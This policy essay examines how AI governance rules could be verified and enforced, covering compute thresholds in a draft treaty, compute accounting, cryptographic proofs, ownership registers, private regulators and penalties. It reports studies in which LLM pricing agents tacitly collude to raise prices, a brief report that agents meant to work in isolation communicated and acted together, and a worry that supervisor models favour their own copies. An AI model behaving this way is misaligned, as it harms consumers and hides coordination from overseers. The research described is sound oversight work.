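Companies already want signed hardware records for their own purposes. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for recording which software, policies and data an AI agent used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). AMD, Intel and Microsoft supported its development. Such a record can reassure a bank about its cloud provider, but the bank and the provider both want it to work, whereas a state hiding a training run would try to make it fail.

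### People who know

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. A treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations, and inspectors could question engineers separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes ready to implement. These programmes reveal little about the technology if the rules limit reports to violations and keep them confidential. Intelligence work is also available now, but it is more adversarial, and a state may be unwilling to show other countries how it got its information.

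How well these layers work depends on how many people must keep the secret and how loyal they are. Today a large training project needs many engineers, and any of them might reveal it. If loyal AI systems replaced them, as in Dai's giant firm, a secret laboratory would have few potential informers. Automation may therefore weaken the layer that governments could use first more than it weakens the others.

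Baker and colleagues relied on combining several layers of monitoring rather than perfecting one. If each of six layers had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were independent, together they would catch it 88 per cent of the time. To deter violations, the sanction would then have to exceed about 1.1 times the gain, instead of 3.3 times with one layer. But six layers would be little better than one if they failed together, and their failures would probably be related, because a host government that obstructs inspectors would also obstruct the sensors and interviews.

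### The thresholds in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building artificial superintelligence with present methods could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It limits the size of a training run and the number of chips in one place.

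| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Permitted training above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The upper limit on training compute is lower than what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

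A developer who wants to do a training run between the limits would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would also check that the run uses only methods on an approved list.

Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. A register would list each cluster's location, chips and connections, and would be updated at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The draft leaves sanctions and stronger measures against violators to other articles.

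The limit of 16 chips fits the training thresholds fairly well. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster could break the upper limit only by waiting a long time or secretly connecting it to others. Few individuals own that many chips, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft bans everyone from training the largest models, with exceptions for uses such as medicine, rather than licensing one operator to train them. A licensed monopoly would need the same registers and inspectors, because it would also have to show that nobody else was training such models. The draft's rules concern training, but a monopoly would also have to control who runs the finished model. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that controls on running models would be more invasive and that the political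 will for their treaty did not yet exist.

### Accounting for a company's compute

Some researchers would rather slow all AI developers down gradually, which they call pacing, than prohibit large training runs outright. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that nearly any pacing rule, short of switching the chips off, requires an audited account of how a company uses its compute. An auditor would have to establish that the known chips did what the company claims and that the company has no others. Even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, fails if the company can run the model on unaudited machines.

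Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company could produce this account:

1. It logs every job, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and, where relevant, the model and data.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs by purpose. Any research that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company adds an estimate of idle time.
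3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it has classified as something other than capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

In an invented example, a company under no restraint spends 66 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, including 2 per cent on customer requests that it later uses for training. Serving other customers takes 19 per cent. After pacing, the share for capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent. Pacing is easier for a company to accept than a shutdown, because the chips it withdraws from research can earn money from customers. In the deterrence condition, the gain from violation is therefore smaller than under a rule that leaves the chips idle.

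Dean and Larsen thought their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, given how much companies would gain by cheating. They argued that extra auditing could keep the error near 6 per cent even under strong pressure, though this is an estimate for audits that do not yet exist. If it is right, a company that reports 20 per cent might really be using 26. That is still far below 66, so the slowdown would hold.

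The same error would make a ban on large training runs ineffective. If a company has a million H100s, 6 per cent of its compute is 60,000 chips, which at full speed could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is 500 times the MIRI draft's upper limit. Compute accounts are therefore well suited to limiting how fast companies advance, but much less suited to guaranteeing that no company trains a particular model.

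### How thresholds age

A limit in FLOP restricts the amount of computation, while what worries regulators is the ability of the resulting model. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given ability with less computation every year. Scher and colleagues used an estimate from earlier research that the requirement falls threefold a year. A task that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need

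10^26 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

in five years. At full speed that is about 48 H100s for 100 days instead of 12,000. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost $1.5 million instead of roughly $370 million. The regulator's problem would have moved from a few giant companies to thousands of small ones. After six years the task would just about fit on the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

The rate of decline matters a great deal, but nobody knows it precisely. The table shows how different rates would affect the same task.

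| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after five years (FLOP) | Years until the task fits under 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1 × 10^21 | 2.0 |

After five years, the effects of the slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of about 3,000. Progress is also uneven. According to research cited in the MIRI draft, the transformer design that today's language models rely on reduced the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A regulator that had planned for threefold annual progress would have suddenly lost around two years.

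Regulators could lower the thresholds as training methods improve, but not for long. If the limit of 16 H100s fell threefold a year, it would drop below a single chip in under three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues considered morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their draft instead restricts research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These restrictions might keep the thresholds useful for longer, but they would require policing what scientists may study.

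Lifland raised a related problem with rules that only delay training. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and when training resumes, all that progress takes effect at once. He therefore preferred to limit the compute for research as well. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run for inspectors to notice.

An ownership cap avoids most of this difficulty because it limits a share of the world's compute, such as a tenth, regardless of how much each chip can do. A licensed monopoly stays effective longer if its only purpose is to keep the licensed project ahead of others, since regulators can then raise the threshold as that project advances. It loses effectiveness fastest if its purpose is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, from everyone else indefinitely.

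### Inspection and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, where they could also spy. Daley (2026) pointed out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

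Daley expected the same dispute over AI. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks its workload could learn how quickly a country can assemble compute and which sites support its military. Even mundane summaries of chip use, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model. Better AI analysis makes both monitoring and spying more effective.

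He described the cycle that results. A state that fears espionage releases less information, so the other side is less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more inspections, which increases the fear of espionage. Improving the detectors can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The cycle is plausible, but it doesn't always prevent inspections. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of START, when both sides had a great deal to hide. But missiles in silos are easier than chips to inspect separately from civilian life, and many agreements don't provide for inspection. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to another AMC Insights (2026) post.

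Cryptography can partly reconcile monitoring with confidentiality. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a laboratory might prove that its training run stayed below a limit while keeping its code and model private.

Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype from November 2026, proves a narrower claim, that a particular model produced a particular reply, without revealing the model's parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (small pieces of text) takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. If an auditor asked for proofs of one reply in a thousand, the company would need around 7 per cent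 more computing, which it could manage. FlashProve's team has not guaranteed that the running code matches its mathematical proofs in every detail.

Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify pacing, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). They could show, for instance, that the model answering customers is the one that evaluators tested. But FlashProve covers running models, not training them, and a valid proof for one reply doesn't show what other chips are doing, so a regulator would still need the register and the inspectors.

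Researchers from both countries are at least examining the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) described human oversight, cryptographic proof and monitored infrastructure as complementary methods that differ in maturity. Daley wanted joint tests to measure what each method detects and what information it leaks before governments commit to positions. He accepted that some leakage is unavoidable and that mathematics cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should tolerate.

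The tests would also have to measure speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100 days on 12,000 H100s but just over three weeks on 50,000. By the time inspectors receive a quarterly register, the owners may have finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Daley therefore called for monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

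## Monitoring ownership, firms and AI agents

To keep an economy decentralised, a regulator has to find out who owns each company, who makes its decisions, and whether legally separate companies act as one. Counting every chip in a country may not reveal that two of the registered owners are controlled by the same person, and satellites and gate cameras are little help either. The evidence is in share registers, contracts and the behaviour of software, all of which are easier to change than a data centre.

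### Who owns and controls a company

Competition authorities learn of most large mergers because the law requires companies to report them. In the United States and the European Union, companies must also wait for a review before completing a large deal. But a company that grows by renting twice as many chips and running twice as many copies of an AI system has no merger to report. To enforce an ownership cap, regulators would therefore need to measure each company's size continuously, and audited compute records would be a starting point.

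The regulator also needs a rule for adding up partial holdings. Suppose nobody may own more than 10 per cent of the world's compute. An investor owns all of one company, which has 8 per cent, and 40 per cent of the shares in another, which has 6 per cent. If the law counts her share of the capital, she has

8 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.4 per cent

and is over the limit. If it counts everything she controls, she has 14 per cent when the other shareholders are too scattered to outvote her, and 8 per cent when they are not.

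A person can also control a company through a chain of other companies. Suppose she owns 51 per cent of one company, which owns 51 per cent of a second, which owns 51 per cent of a third. She can decide what the third company does, but her share of its capital is only 0.51³, or about 13 per cent. A cap based on her share of capital would therefore miss most of the chips she controls.

Governments created beneficial-ownership registers to trace ownership through such chains. A company has to name the people who ultimately own or control it, often anyone with more than 25 per cent. Five nominees who each hold 20 per cent for the same person can stay below that threshold, and they break the law only if they hide the arrangement. The registers also have larger gaps. Britain opened one in 2016 but for years did little to check what companies declared, and began requiring proof of identity only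 in November 2025. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to member states' registers, so fewer outsiders can spot a false entry. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners at all. A worldwide cap would therefore start with poor ownership records in the country where several of the largest AI developers are based.

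Automation would probably make it cheaper to hide who owns a firm. A shell company needs someone to file its accounts and answer its letters, and an AI agent could do that for a thousand shell companies.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Even a perfect register of owners would not reveal companies that coordinate without merging. In the earlier merger example, the two competitors could earn the same 1,600 as a merged company if both kept their price at 60, without any shares changing hands.

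People who fix prices usually have to talk, which leaves messages and witnesses. Even so, authorities detect fewer than one cartel in five, according to estimates cited in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (Crane, 2024). Software may not need to communicate to fix prices, so its collusion could be even harder to detect.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which software tries different actions, records the profit from each, and gradually favours the most profitable. The basic version had two sellers, and each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would charge about 1.93. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive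 price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

The threat of retaliation can deter a seller from cutting its price if a price war would cost it more than the cut gains. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the same market to four sellers. Each earns 0.08 a period if all of them compete, and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, an immediate gain of 0.14. If the others respond with competitive prices, it earns 0.12 less than it did at the monopoly price in each period of the price war. After two such periods it is worse off than if it had kept its price at 2.05.

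Economists still dispute whether the programs really collude. Some of the research Lee reviewed suggests they settle on high prices because they have explored too few alternatives. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters to a regulator because, if too little exploration is the cause, a better-designed program might compete.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices, because they had no direct record of adoption. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was already changing. To allow for this, they used adoption decisions made at the brand's headquarters.

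Assad's 2020 working paper reported that petrol stations' margins rose by 9 per cent after they adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. If the software had merely helped stations to judge demand, those without competitors should have gained as well, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. There was no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the petrol brands or the software companies. The study was possible because Germany makes its petrol prices public. In most other markets, a regulator would first have to collect the data.

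### Copies of one model

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer pointed out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that language models don't need this training because their developers have already trained them. They put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 periods at a time and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents did not know that their competitor was software. Prices soon rose above the competitive level.

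Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. When the instructions stressed profit a second time, the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. When another version mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and her colleagues also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, after which the agent set substantially higher prices. The main result persisted with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

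An inspector could read either set of instructions and find nothing about collusion. The stated aim in these experiments was long-run profit, which nearly every company pursues. This counts against Crane's claim that, because someone has to state an AI system's aims explicitly, they are easier to discern than a human manager's.

A dispersal rule would increase the number of sellers, which is the traditional remedy for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, all instructed to value future profit.

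| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms that all used GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level, mainly because the leading firms held back output.

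Lee found that profits depended heavily on which model the firms used. Four firms using Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and four using Gemini captured 72 per cent. Firms using DeepSeek captured 24 per cent, and those using GPT captured none because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. These were the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, so the figures may not apply to better ones.

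At 79 per cent, each firm earns about 0.18 a period, more than twice its profit under competition. The four firms could have unrelated owners and separate headquarters, comply with any limit on ownership, and still earn most of what a single owner would. Firms running copies of one model may find it easier to keep prices high without talking than firms running different models. Each firm has to guess what price its competitors will settle on and how they would react to a cut, and a competitor running the same model probably decides in much the same way.

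Requiring competitors to use different models might lower prices, but the effect seems to depend on which models are paired. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were only 8 per cent above the competitive level when they paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program that kept adapting. But when they paired a larger language model with a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices were 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost as high as with two identical models.

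In Lee's experiment, markets where firms used different models were on average no less collusive than markets where all firms used the same one. Only the market with four different models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini made markets more collusive, because it opened with a high price and its competitors settled a few cents below. A law that required firms to use different suppliers would therefore leave much of the collusion in place. Blame would also be hard to assign, since Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms that followed it.

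Investigators can copy pricing software and run it again, which they cannot do with a human cartel. A regulator could collect the pricing agents used in a market and test them in a simulation. But the outcome depends on the combination of agents. Four sellers choosing among four models can form 35 combinations, of which Lee tested 11. Ten sellers choosing among ten models can form 92,378, even if the agents' instructions stay the same.

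Even a clear result might not prove an offence. Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to fix prices, and Crane described a range of cases in which software makes such an agreement progressively harder to establish. Companies that agree to use an algorithm to fix prices have plainly broken the law. If they separately hand their pricing to the same outside algorithm, a court would probably still find an agreement. It would have to interpret the law much more broadly if each company built its own algorithm knowing that this would lead to high prices, and it might have no remedy if an autonomous system arrived at high prices on its own. Firms that happen to use the same general-purpose model are difficult to place in this range, because they share a supplier but aren't buying a pricing service from it.

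The antitrust scholar Jonathan Baker has proposed that courts presume an agreement in some of these cases. The presumption would apply to companies that compete in several markets and set prices by algorithm, if rapid price matching deters them from undercutting each other and new competitors are unlikely to change this. Companies could rebut it with evidence of how their algorithms respond to the market. A dispersal law could go further and treat firms as one seller whenever they behave as one, though it would punish some companies that had not coordinated deliberately.

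Instructing agents not to collude is a cheaper remedy, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to such an instruction. Lee described another experiment from 2026, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### Identifying AI agents

In an automated economy, one company could run a hundred thousand AI agents that buy, sell and sign contracts through different accounts. To apply a dispersal rule to them, a regulator would have to connect each transaction to an agent and each agent to someone responsible for it. Each agent could present a signed identifier in every deal. A register would link the identifier to a person or company, which would be liable for what the agent did.

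Suppose 300 small firms each make a third of a per cent of the sales in a market. If the register links the agents of 90 of them to one owner, the regulator can see that she has 30 per cent of the market. Without the register, the 90 firms would appear unrelated.

Registering AI agents has the same weakness as registering companies, because the person who signs for an agent may be a front for whoever instructs it. Some agents may also go unregistered. A law could make their contracts unenforceable, which would give honest trading partners a reason to check an agent's identifier first. But two companies that both want to avoid the register could still deal with each other through unregistered agents.

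China already has a register of algorithms, which it built mainly to control online content. Companies' filings must include the provider's name, the type of algorithm, details of how it works and an assessment of its safety (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). Services that generate synthetic media also have to verify their users' real identities. A similar register could record which companies depend on the same model, information that an ownership register would not show.

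The regulator would also need logs of what agents did. Logs of payments and prices would reveal more if they also recorded the model, its instructions and the data it received, since all three affected prices in the experiments. The logs should also include messages between agents. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated and acted together.

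Publishing these logs could make collusion worse. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level when both agents could see each other's past prices, but only 7 per cent above it when one had less data. A seller cannot punish a rival's price cut that it does not notice. The US Justice Department similarly accused RealPage of helping competitors to coordinate by sharing information. A regulator should therefore keep detailed logs to itself or release them late. It would then hold the trade secrets of most of the economy, which could be stolen or misused.

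### Regulating the system instead of its users

If thousands of companies rely on the same few AI systems, a regulator could supervise those systems rather than each company. Morse's *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* makes this argument about software that files tax returns, records working hours and answers copyright complaints. Tax authorities miss many errors because they cannot examine every return. But when a program such as TurboTax makes the same error for all its users, the authority has to find it only once.

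Morse proposed making the developer of an automated system, rather than its users, liable for its errors. The developer would pay even if nobody had been careless, but could recover money from a user who had entered false facts. Damages would be multiplied to cover everyone affected by the same fault. If a fault cost the state 200 on each of 50,000 returns, a single case could recover 10 million. Developers of aggressive software would have to charge more to cover this risk.

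Enforcement through model providers would suit a dispersal rule in some ways. A company that provides a model over the internet could log every agent running on it, refuse service to unregistered firms and correct a tendency to collude in all the agents at once. Such enforcement would not cover open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer.

Morse also warned that a regulator might become too close to the companies behind a few large systems. The companies could shape the law in their favour, or the government could influence the systems to serve its own interests, which she called reverse capture. Users would have little say in either case, and some might lose the chance to test a new interpretation of the law in court.

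Reverse capture is especially serious for a dispersal rule. If a government can change how a thousand independent firms behave by giving an order to one model provider, the firms' independence gives little protection against that government. The regulator would raise p, the chance of detecting violations, by relying on the kind of concentration it exists to prevent.

### Private regulators

Governments may lack the engineers to do this monitoring themselves. Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would supervise.

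Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each company chooses one of these regulators, pays it and submits to its rules, and may later switch to another. The regulators can collect fines and may develop their own technology, for example to sample a bank's transactions automatically. The government audits their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail. Hadfield and Clark argued that the government would then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that the regulators would invest in better methods because they could sell them in many countries.

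The weakness is that companies choose their own regulator. Suppose a company can gain 100 by secretly coordinating with a competitor, but if caught must give up that gain and lose another 200. A strict regulator that detects half of all violations makes this unprofitable, because the expected loss of 150 exceeds the gain. A lenient regulator that detects a quarter leaves the company 25 ahead on average, so the company would pay up to 25 more to be its client. Honest companies gain nothing from strictness and would choose the cheapest regulator.

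Hadfield and Clark recognised this danger. They relied on the threat that a regulator would lose its licence, and noted that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated. They also cited two past failures as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had far too little money to check the work.

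Using private regulators works best when the government can measure the outcome independently, as it can by counting car accidents. But no such count reveals hidden ownership or silent coordination, so a lenient regulator might report for years that it had found neither. The government would have to investigate a random sample of companies itself, which requires some of the expertise it wanted private regulators to provide.

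Hadfield and Clark expected competition between regulators to fail if an industry had only two or three firms. The scheme is therefore of little use for a licensed monopoly on the most capable models, because the monopolist would be every regulator's only possible client.

### Using AI as the supervisor

An official who reads 100 contracts a day would need about 400 years to read 10 million. AI systems could read contracts as companies sign them, and follow ownership chains or compare prices at the same time. If this raised the chance of detection from one in five to four in five, the sanction needed to deter a violation would drop from five times the gain to 1.25 times. Companies would use AI too. Crane expected an arms race over detection and thought the companies had the advantage.

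False alarms limit how much a regulator gains from speed. Suppose a country has a million pairs of competing firms, and 100 of the pairs are coordinating. A system that detects 90 per cent of the guilty pairs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would report 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. Human investigators would spend nearly all their time on innocent companies. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent pair in 10,000, there would be about 100 false cases alongside the 90 real ones, which an agency could manage. But if the system could impose penalties without human review, it would still penalise the innocent companies in those 100 cases.

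A regulator can test its monitoring system by planting invented violations and counting how many the system finds. If it finds 80 out of 100, its true detection rate for violations of that type is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The test provides little evidence of how well the system detects schemes that nobody at the agency thought to invent, so outsiders should design some of the planted violations.

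The supervisor should also run on a different model from the agents it watches, because two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things and might even favour each other. Lee cited an experiment in which language models forming networks preferred links to models like themselves. That is weak evidence about supervision, but a regulator could check by giving several models the same planted violations and comparing what each one misses.

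## Penalties on companies and on those who run AI agents

Better monitoring lowers the penalty that a rule needs, but the violator still has to be able to pay it. At a detection rate of one in five, deterring the two monopolies' merger, which gains them 400, takes a sanction of over 2,000, but the merged company earns only 1,600. A fine limited to that profit works only if

*p* × 1,600 > 400

so the regulator would have to catch more than one violator in four.

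Courts can seize a company's cash, buildings and chips as well as a year's profit, so the true limit is usually higher than 1,600. But a company planning a large violation may deliberately own very little.

### Violators who cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people take too little care when they could cause damage that exceeds the value of what they own. They ignore the excess because no court can make them pay for it.

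Suppose an AI developer owns 6,000 and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage of 10,000. A safeguard costing 40 would halve that chance, preventing expected damage of 50, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any damage, however careful it was, but it can pay no more than 6,000. The safeguard would cut its expected payment from 60 to 30, which saves less than the safeguard costs, so the developer won't buy it. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it lacked the safeguard. Buying the safeguard would remove the whole expected payment of 60, so the developer buys it.

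Negligence rules therefore work better than strict liability against companies with few assets, provided courts know which precautions to demand. Courts often won't know this for new AI systems. A government can also make a parent company liable for its subsidiaries, or require a deposit before anyone starts work.

George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) added another constraint, now known as marginal deterrence. If a small theft already brings the worst punishment, a thief has no reason to stop at a small one. A law that broke up every company holding more than a tenth of the world's compute would have this fault. A company with 11 per cent would already face being broken up, so the law would not deter it from growing to 30 per cent. Similarly, an unlicensed laboratory that has trained a forbidden model should face a further penalty for releasing it.

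Such a scale of penalties is hard to build when a laboratory has limited assets. If a court can take at most 1,600 and reserves that penalty for release, it might threaten 800 for training. A laboratory that gains 400 from training alone would then stop only if its chance of getting caught was more than one in two.

### How often regulators catch violators

In *Price Fixing* (1991), Bryant and Eckard estimated that American price-fixers faced at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of indictment in any one year. They wrote "at most" because their sample contained only cartels that the authorities eventually caught. If the chance were 15 per cent a year, the authorities would catch about 62 per cent of cartels within six years. But profit also accumulates each year, so deterring a violation worth 400 a year would take a sanction of nearly 2,700.

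*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. The estimate comes from comparing former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. When the firm collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and attracted unusual scrutiny, so most of their frauds probably came to light. If only a third of frauds are discovered, a penalty has to exceed three times the gain to deter fraud. Hidden ownership might be harder to find than accounting fraud, since it need not leave investors with a loss to complain about.

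*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviews research on whether harsher or more certain punishment deters crime better. It finds much stronger evidence for the deterrent effect of raising the chance of arrest than for that of lengthening sentences that are already long. Most of this research concerns individuals and ordinary crime, so it is a weak guide to how a company will behave when its lawyers can calculate the odds of being punished.

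Delaying a fine weakens its effect on a company, though. If the company can earn 20 per cent a year on its money, paying a fine of 2,000 after five years is equivalent to paying about 800 today. To have the same effect as an immediate fine of 2,000, the later fine would have to be nearly 5,000.

### What legislatures have enacted

Existing AI laws regulate conduct rather than ownership, but their penalties show what legislatures have been willing to impose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* reproduces the EU AI Act's clause on prohibited practices, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out the lower penalty tiers. The figures for the American laws come from Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

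| Law | Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 99 | Prohibited AI practices | €35m or 7% of yearly worldwide turnover |
| EU, Article 99 | Other duties of companies that provide or use AI systems | €15m or 3% |
| EU, Article 99 | Misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% |
| EU, Article 101 | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15m or 3% |
| California, SB 53 | Missing reports, false statements, or breach of the developer's own safety framework | $1m per violation |
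| New York, RAISE Act | Missing or false reports | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California, plus failure to obtain an audit | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

For companies, the higher of the two EU figures applies. The EU has postponed many of the duties that Article 99 covers.

The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. California and New York apply theirs to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and the smallest of these takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If one violation in five is detected, a $1 million fine deters only violations that gain the company less than $200,000. California's SB 53 is meant to guard against catastrophes that cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's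 *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Both states considered larger penalties. An analysis for the California Legislature records that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, and New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier California bill would have tied penalties to the cost of compute, at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the first penalty could have reached $50 million. Tying penalties to compute costs suits a structural rule better than a fixed maximum does, because the penalty grows with the project.

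Penalties can also grow the longer a violation continues. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a US Senate bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million.

Only the state attorney general can seek the American penalties in the table. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in September 2026 that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised. The group could publicise the alleged violation but could not ask a court to impose the fine.

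### Article 101 and a fast-growing company

The European Commission's *Article 101* covers the companies most likely to seek a monopoly on advanced AI. Under the article, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, hears its defence, and considers the gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

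A maximum fine of 3 per cent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. The maximum is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so if revenue has grown fivefold since then, it is only 0.6 per cent of current revenue, or about two days' worth. In EU competition cases, the preceding year is the one before the decision. If the Commission reads Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, a long investigation of a growing company raises the maximum fine but delays the payment.

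Now suppose that obeying a rule would delay a company's next model by one month. The following sums are the author's own. They assume that the delay sets back all the company's revenue by a month, that growth continues at the same rate, and that the Commission is certain to impose the maximum fine. If revenue doubles every six months, the delay lowers it at each later date by

1 − 2^(−1/6) ≈ 11 per cent

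for as long as that growth lasts. The table compares this loss with the maximum fine at different rates of growth.

| Revenue compared with the preceding year | Revenue lost through a one-month delay | Maximum fine, as a share of current yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 times | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 times (doubling every six months) | 10.9% | 0.75% |
| 5 times | 12.6% | 0.6% |

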